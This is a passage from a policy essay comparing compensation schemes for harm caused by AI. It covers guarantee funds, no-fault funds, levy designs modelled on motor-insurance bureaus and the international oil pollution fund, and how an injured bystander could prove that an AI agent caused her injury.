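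Under the scheme, an AI company's competitors owe money only if a court first holds that company liable. Friedman lists attacks on power grids and new biological weapons among the dangers, and in many such cases the attacker would be a user breaking the developer's terms. If the developer persuaded the court that the user's crime was the only legal cause of the harm, its competitors would owe nothing. Victims would then go uncompensated if the user could not pay, because the scheme only covers developers that cannot pay.

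### What the passer-by would receive

The table compares the proposals. "Not stated" means that the proposal has no clear rule on the point.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who pays | Must someone be liable? | Recourse | Does a user's breach matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guarantee funds** | | | | | |
| Parliament, 2017 | Damage by robots without insurance cover | Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
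| Expert Group, 2019 | Damage by unidentified or uninsured technology | Not stated | Yes | Recommended for insurers, not stated for the fund | Not stated |
| Parliament, 2020 | Exceptional cases, such as systems not yet classified as high-risk | Preferably not taxpayers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Directive 2024/2853 | Damage by defective products when no business is liable or able to pay | Each country decides, preferably not taxpayers | No, but the product must be defective | Each country decides | Only if it means the product was not defective |
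| **No-fault funds** | | | | | |
| Pearl | Injury or death from fully autonomous cars | Buyers and sellers of the cars | No | None described | Not stated |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Harm that liability law cannot deal with | AI companies | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| High-risk AI fund, 2024 | Injury or death from high-risk AI | Providers or distributors | No | Possible | Not stated |
| Tran | Harm in regulatory sandboxes | The state | No | Not stated | Not stated |
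| **Catastrophe backstops** | | | | | |
| Trout | Disasters that private insurers cannot cover | The government, which charges developers fees | Yes, the developer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Friedman | Catastrophes that the liable company cannot pay for | Other leading AI companies | Yes, an AI company | Possible, through loans | Only if it protects the developer from liability |

Suppose again that the passer-by has lost £400,000, the firm has £50,000, and its insurer refuses to pay because the firm had switched off human approval.

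A guarantee fund like the one the Expert Group recommended could pay her the full £400,000 if the law required the firm to insure the agent and the fund treated a refused claim like a missing policy. If the fund had recourse, it could recover up to £50,000 from the firm. If insurance was voluntary, as it is now for an ordinary gate, she would get nothing under the recommendation. A scheme under Directive 2024/2853 would help her only if the agent was defective and the developer either could not pay or was not liable.

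The no-fault funds would give very different results. The 2024 design would compensate her for her injury if the agent counted as high-risk. A fund based on Pearl's might reject her claim because a person was supposed to approve each command, or pay her but cap compensation for pain and suffering. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's schemes would probably reject her claim because the accident was foreseeable, and Tran's would reject it because the firm was not in a sandbox.

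The catastrophe backstops would pay her nothing, because an injury costing £400,000 is far too small to trigger them.

A no-fault fund that covered the accident would pay a bystander who never learned who was running the AI agent, since she would not need to identify a wrongdoer. A guarantee fund would pay her only if its rules covered unidentified users as well as unidentified technology.

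## Can the motor model be carried over to AI?

The motor model would work fairly well for AI that moves vehicles and machinery, but badly for chatbots, fraud and fake images. Compulsory insurance and a guarantee fund suit cars because of six features of driving:

- Every car has a number plate and an entry in a register, so the authorities can find out which ones lack insurance.
- The law makes it clear who must insure each car or journey.
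- A crash happens at a particular time and place.
- Most of the serious losses are physical injuries, which courts have long experience of valuing.
- Insurers have records of millions of earlier claims.
- A crash rarely hurts more than a few people, so one year's claims look much like the next year's.

The table gives a rough comparison with different uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Register | One obvious person to insure | Identifiable event | Mostly physical injury | Claims records | Few victims at once |
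|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Usually |
| Robots and powered machinery | Possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Usually |
| Tools for licensed professionals | Of the professionals | Yes | Often | Often | Some | Usually |
| General chatbots | No | No | Sometimes | No | Few | No |
| Downloaded open-weight models | No | No | Depends on use | Depends on use | Few | No |
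| Online agents acting across borders | No | No | Sometimes | No | Few | No |
| Fraud, defamation and fake images | No | No | Often | No | Few | Varies |

### Where AI fits

A self-driving car has a number plate and an insurance policy like any other car. As Faure and Li point out, the duty to insure attaches to the vehicle, so an injured pedestrian can claim without first working out whether the owner, the software developer or the manager of a "smart" road was to blame.

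A delivery robot or an AI-operated gate has no number plate, but a government could require one, as many already do for drones. A hospital that uses AI to read scans already has a licence and usually malpractice cover, so its regulator could require that cover to include AI.

Lior (2022), in *Insuring AI*, argues for extending existing insurance in this way instead of designing a special AI policy. Lior thinks regulators and insurers lack the knowledge and time to build a new scheme before AI becomes part of ordinary business, and expected insurers to adjust the policies that businesses already buy. Some insurers have since excluded AI from those policies, so extending existing cover to everyone who needs it would now take legislation.

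Even with cars, a single error could hurt more people when the cars drive themselves. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but a bad software update could reach 100,000 cars overnight.

### Where AI does not fit

Insurance Europe argues that compulsory insurance works only when the risks are similar enough. Gates pose fairly similar risks, but the uses of a general chatbot do not, since the same subscription can produce a recipe, a wrong dose of medicine or a false accusation. Insurers would be unsure both how likely a chatbot is to cause a loss and how large the loss could be. Faure and Li explain that insurers may charge extra for either kind of uncertainty.

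Copies of a downloaded model can run on computers that neither the developer nor any regulator knows about, so a duty to insure each copy would be almost impossible to enforce. It makes more sense to regulate the equipment that the model controls, such as a gate, because equipment is much easier to find than a copy of the model.

Compensating victims of foreign drivers is fairly easy because cars carry number plates and national motor bureaus settle claims for one another's drivers. An AI agent, however, can harm people in a country it never visibly entered. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm may well be liable, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The victim may also live in a country where few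 businesses carry insurance.

Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead. A motor bureau's usual evidence, such as hospital records and a police accident report, would not have helped to value the harm to his reputation. Victims of fake sexual images have a similar problem.

Fraud fits the model worst. Fraudsters won't buy liability insurance, so honest users would pay all the premiums. Rules requiring platforms to remove images and banks to refund payments would probably help these victims more than a bureau could.

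### Who should have to insure?

For the gate, the best candidate is whoever keeps it, regardless of what software operates it or who sends the commands. This would help most in the variant where a stranger with a false account closes the gate, because nobody can find the stranger but the gate still has a keeper with a policy. The keeper in that variant has done nothing wrong, so an ordinary liability policy would pay nothing. The law would also have to make the keeper or the insurer liable without fault, as Britain does with self-driving cars.

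Developers would not need a second policy, but the keeper's insurer could still claim against them for defects.

An agent that acts only online passes through no checkpoint where a duty to insure could be imposed. The firm using it is the nearest equivalent to a driver, but no regulator has a list of such firms. Collecting contributions to a fund from a few large companies is more realistic here than making every user buy insurance.

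### Who should pay the levy?

Legislators could charge developers according to their revenue from AI, which is fairly easy to measure because companies already report their income to tax authorities. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A developer that sells hospitals a carefully tested model at a high price would pay more than one that sells an unsafe agent cheaply, and a developer that gives its model away might pay nothing. Legislators would also have to decide whose revenue counts when a developer sells to a software company that then sells to the gate firm.

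A levy on computing use would cover free models run in commercial data centres, which already meter their customers, but not those run on private computers. It would also charge the same for an hour of making cartoons as for an hour of operating a crane. A levy on the computing used to train a model would reflect the risk of accidents even less closely, since most of that risk depends on what people later do with the model.

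Professional users are closest to the danger. The fund could charge them for each machine, with a higher rate for a crane than for a robot vacuum cleaner, much as Germany's motor fund takes account of vehicle type. But someone would have to find and bill thousands of small firms, and those that ignore safety rules would probably not pay.

Insurers could collect the levy most cheaply, because they already know what they cover and bill their customers. This works only if the law requires firms to have insurance, because a levy makes voluntary insurance more expensive and a firm can avoid paying by going without it.

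A levy on insurers therefore seems the best way to finance a bureau that backs up compulsory insurance for machinery. A levy on large developers' revenue would be a cruder way to finance a broader fund, but the fund could at least collect it.

### The oil pollution fund

The international fund for tanker spills already charges businesses that benefit from a dangerous trade. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the fund, whether or not they own tankers. Governments set up the organisation that runs it, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), in 1978. In the fund's treaty, which IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reproduces, governments agreed that the shipping industry should not bear the whole cost of spills.

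According to IOPC Funds (2025), a company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a member country in a year. The fund divides the money it needs by the total oil that contributors received. In November 2025, its members decided to raise £8 million for administration and smaller payments. Contributors had received about 1.445 billion tonnes, so they owed roughly half a penny a tonne.

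The members also decided to raise £26.5 million for three large spills. Each company's share for a spill depends on how much oil it received in the year before that spill. A company that received 10 million tonnes in each of those years would owe about £236,000 in total, and one just above the threshold would owe about £3,500.

The threshold spares small businesses and limits the number of bills. A company can't stay under it by splitting itself up, because the treaty adds together the oil that businesses under common control receive in the same country. If the fund collects too much for a large spill, it returns the surplus. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, contributors paid £118 million and later got £51.2 million back.

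The fund can also pay when the wrongdoer is unknown and uninsured. In February 2024, a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled fuel oil. The barge was uninsured, and investigators have not established who really owned it or what flag it flew. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records payments of about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025. Trinidad and Tobago received no contributing oil in 2024, so companies in other countries, led by India, Japan and South Korea, finance the fund. Victims of foreign AI agents would need a similar arrangement.

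The system depends on governments reporting who received oil. At the end of 2025, 30 member states had reports missing, and the Dominican Republic was 26 years behind. Even so, contributors had paid 98 percent of what they owed. The fund can postpone payments to the government of a country that is two years behind, and since 2023 it has been able to bill companies based on estimates.

An AI fund could copy the threshold, the refunds and the rule on linked companies, but it would have trouble finding an equivalent of the tonne. One tonne of crude oil is about as likely to pollute a beach as another, whereas an hour of AI use could be harmless or extremely dangerous.

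### An invented budget

The following figures are invented to show how large a levy might be. Suppose a national AI fund pays 2,000 claims a year, averaging £60,000 each, and developers earn £20 billion a year from AI in that country.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---:|
| Compensation | £120 million |
| Administration | £18 million |
| Money recovered from wrongdoers | −£6 million |
| **Levy needed** | **£132 million** |

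The levy would be 0.66 percent of revenue. If developers passed all of it on, a firm that spent £1,000 a month on AI would pay an extra £6.60.

The assumption about recoveries is close to what Britain's motor bureau achieves. The number of claims is much more uncertain, because nobody has run such a fund. If claims, administration and recoveries all doubled, the levy would be 1.32 percent, which developers could still afford.

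### When one fault injures thousands of people

Suppose instead that a faulty update causes a popular AI agent to give 50,000 people the wrong dose of a medicine. If their claims also average £60,000, the total is £3 billion, or 25 years of ordinary compensation. Raising that much in one year would take another 15 percent of the developers' revenue.

Insurers can normally predict their costs because they cover many separate risks, but copies of the same software can all fail together. The fund would need some combination of a cap, reinsurance and state backing.

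The oil fund caps total compensation for a spill, including the shipowner's share, at 203 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about £208 million. Countries can join a supplementary fund that raises the cap to 750 million Special Drawing Rights, or about £767 million. If claims exceed the cap, every victim receives the same percentage of her loss.

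With a cap of £500 million, the 50,000 victims in the example would receive an average of £10,000 each, a sixth of their losses. The cap would keep the fund solvent, but the victims would bear the other £2.5 billion in losses, which the fund was meant to cover.

The fund could pay the first £150 million itself and buy reinsurance for the next £850 million. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of an event that used all of the reinsurance, the reinsurers would pay £8.5 million a year on average. They would charge considerably more, because nobody knows whether the true chance is 1 percent or 5 percent. Some might refuse to sell the cover.

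**State backing.** The government could provide the remaining £2 billion. Tran notes that governments sometimes do this for nuclear accidents, but asks what would justify using public money to support private AI risks when the public benefit may be less clear than that of vaccination or renewable energy. A loan would partly meet this objection, because taxpayers would lose money only if the industry could not repay it. If developers repaid the loan over ten years, they would owe £200 million a year, or an extra 1 percent of their revenue, plus interest.

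The fund would also need enough staff to assess all the claims. When a small tanker, the *Princess Empress*, sank in the Philippines in 2023, the spill led to 40,842 claims, mainly from the fishing industry. The oil fund and the ship's insurer opened a joint claims office, and 36,873 claims had received a payment by the end of 2025. But the claims averaged only about £1,250, and serious injuries take much longer to assess, so an AI fund would have to make interim payments.

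### Proving that an AI system caused the harm

Claimants to the oil fund must prove that the pollution came from a ship but need not identify the ship, which helps when nobody can identify the wrongdoer. The IOPC Funds have raised £7 million for a 2021 spill in Israel that they list without a ship's name. An AI fund could similarly require the passer-by to prove that an AI system closed the gate, without requiring her to identify the user.

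Three sets of records would probably settle the question. The gate's controller could show when it received the command and from what address. The developer's server could show whether its model had just sent a matching command, which version sent it, and whether a person approved it. Sensors in the motor could rule out a mechanical fault. If the model sent a command at 8:14:06 and the gate received it at 8:14:07, the passer-by would have good evidence even if the account was in a false name.

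These records may not last long. Once the EU's rules on high-risk AI apply, providers and professional users will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person in England normally has three years to sue. The fund would need the power to make companies preserve their logs as soon as a victim reports an accident. If the agent ran on the user's own computer, the gate's controller might hold the only available record. The law could therefore require controllers on dangerous machinery to log where each command comes from.

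Logs can show what an AI system did without showing why. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) considered what an expert could prove about accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed that the defendant would cooperate and hand over its documents, training data and logs, but the expert would still face serious difficulties. Many AI systems learn statistical patterns instead of causes, so a system that recognises an object in one kind of light may miss it in another. It may be impossible to trace how a system reached a decision, and a system that keeps learning may have changed since the accident.

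The passer-by could lose even with perfect records if she has to prove that a defect made the agent close the gate, but the records should be enough if she has to prove only that the agent closed it on her. This is a strong argument for making the operator of dangerous machinery liable without fault, because a guarantee fund normally pays only when somebody would have been liable.

Legislators could go further and make companies prove that their AI did *not* cause the harm. Faure and Li warn that companies often couldn't prove this either. Companies might then have to pay for injuries they did not cause, and insurers might refuse to cover them.

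Making claims easier to prove also makes fraud easier. A man who trapped his hand in his own gate could blame an unknown AI agent. The fund could borrow the motor bureaus' precautions against false hit-and-run claims, such as requiring police reports and limiting property claims. It should also get logs directly from the company that holds them, since a claimant could use AI to fabricate a log or a video.

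Independent experts can also check whether a loss is plausible. After another Philippine spill, the oil fund hired fisheries specialists to study the local industry before assessing claims. The fund and the insurer rejected 3,503 of the *Princess Empress* claims, though not necessarily for dishonesty.

### Why should victims of AI have their own fund?

Suppose an AI agent closes a gate on one person and a faulty mechanical timer closes a gate on another, and each loses a leg. Neither gate's owner has money or insurance. An AI fund would pay only the first victim, although both have the same injury and the same need for help.

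New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme would treat the two gate victims equally. Neither would need to find a log or prove that AI was involved. The scheme grew out of a 1967 royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse, which argued that the whole community should take responsibility for accident victims. The commission wanted everyone to qualify, whatever the cause of the accident, and gave rehabilitation as much weight as money. The levies that fund the scheme still partly reflect risk, since employers in dangerous industries pay more and drivers pay a levy on petrol.

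But New Zealand's scheme covers accidents and not most illnesses, so someone disabled by a fall usually gets more help than someone disabled by a stroke. It does not pay for damaged property, stolen savings or a ruined reputation. It covers mental injury only in certain cases, such as when a physical injury or a sexual crime caused it. Many people harmed by chatbots and fake images would receive nothing under such a scheme.

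Supporters of an AI fund can reply that few countries seem likely to adopt a scheme like New Zealand's, and that refusing to pay the first gate victim would not help the second. Most countries already give road victims special protection. Britain's motor bureau pays a pedestrian hit by an uninsured van, but not one hit by a brick falling from an uninsured building site. The AI fund's money would also come from the AI industry, so it would not reduce what anyone else receives.

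This is a good reason to make the AI industry pay for the harm it causes, but it does not fully answer the second victim's complaint, which will become harder to dismiss as AI spreads. If nearly every gate eventually contains some AI, the fund will cover most gate accidents and spend money arguing about the software in the rest. Legislators could avoid this by defining the scheme by type of machine. If they required insurance for every powered gate beside a public path, and set up a bureau to pay when a gate was uninsured, both victims would be compensated.
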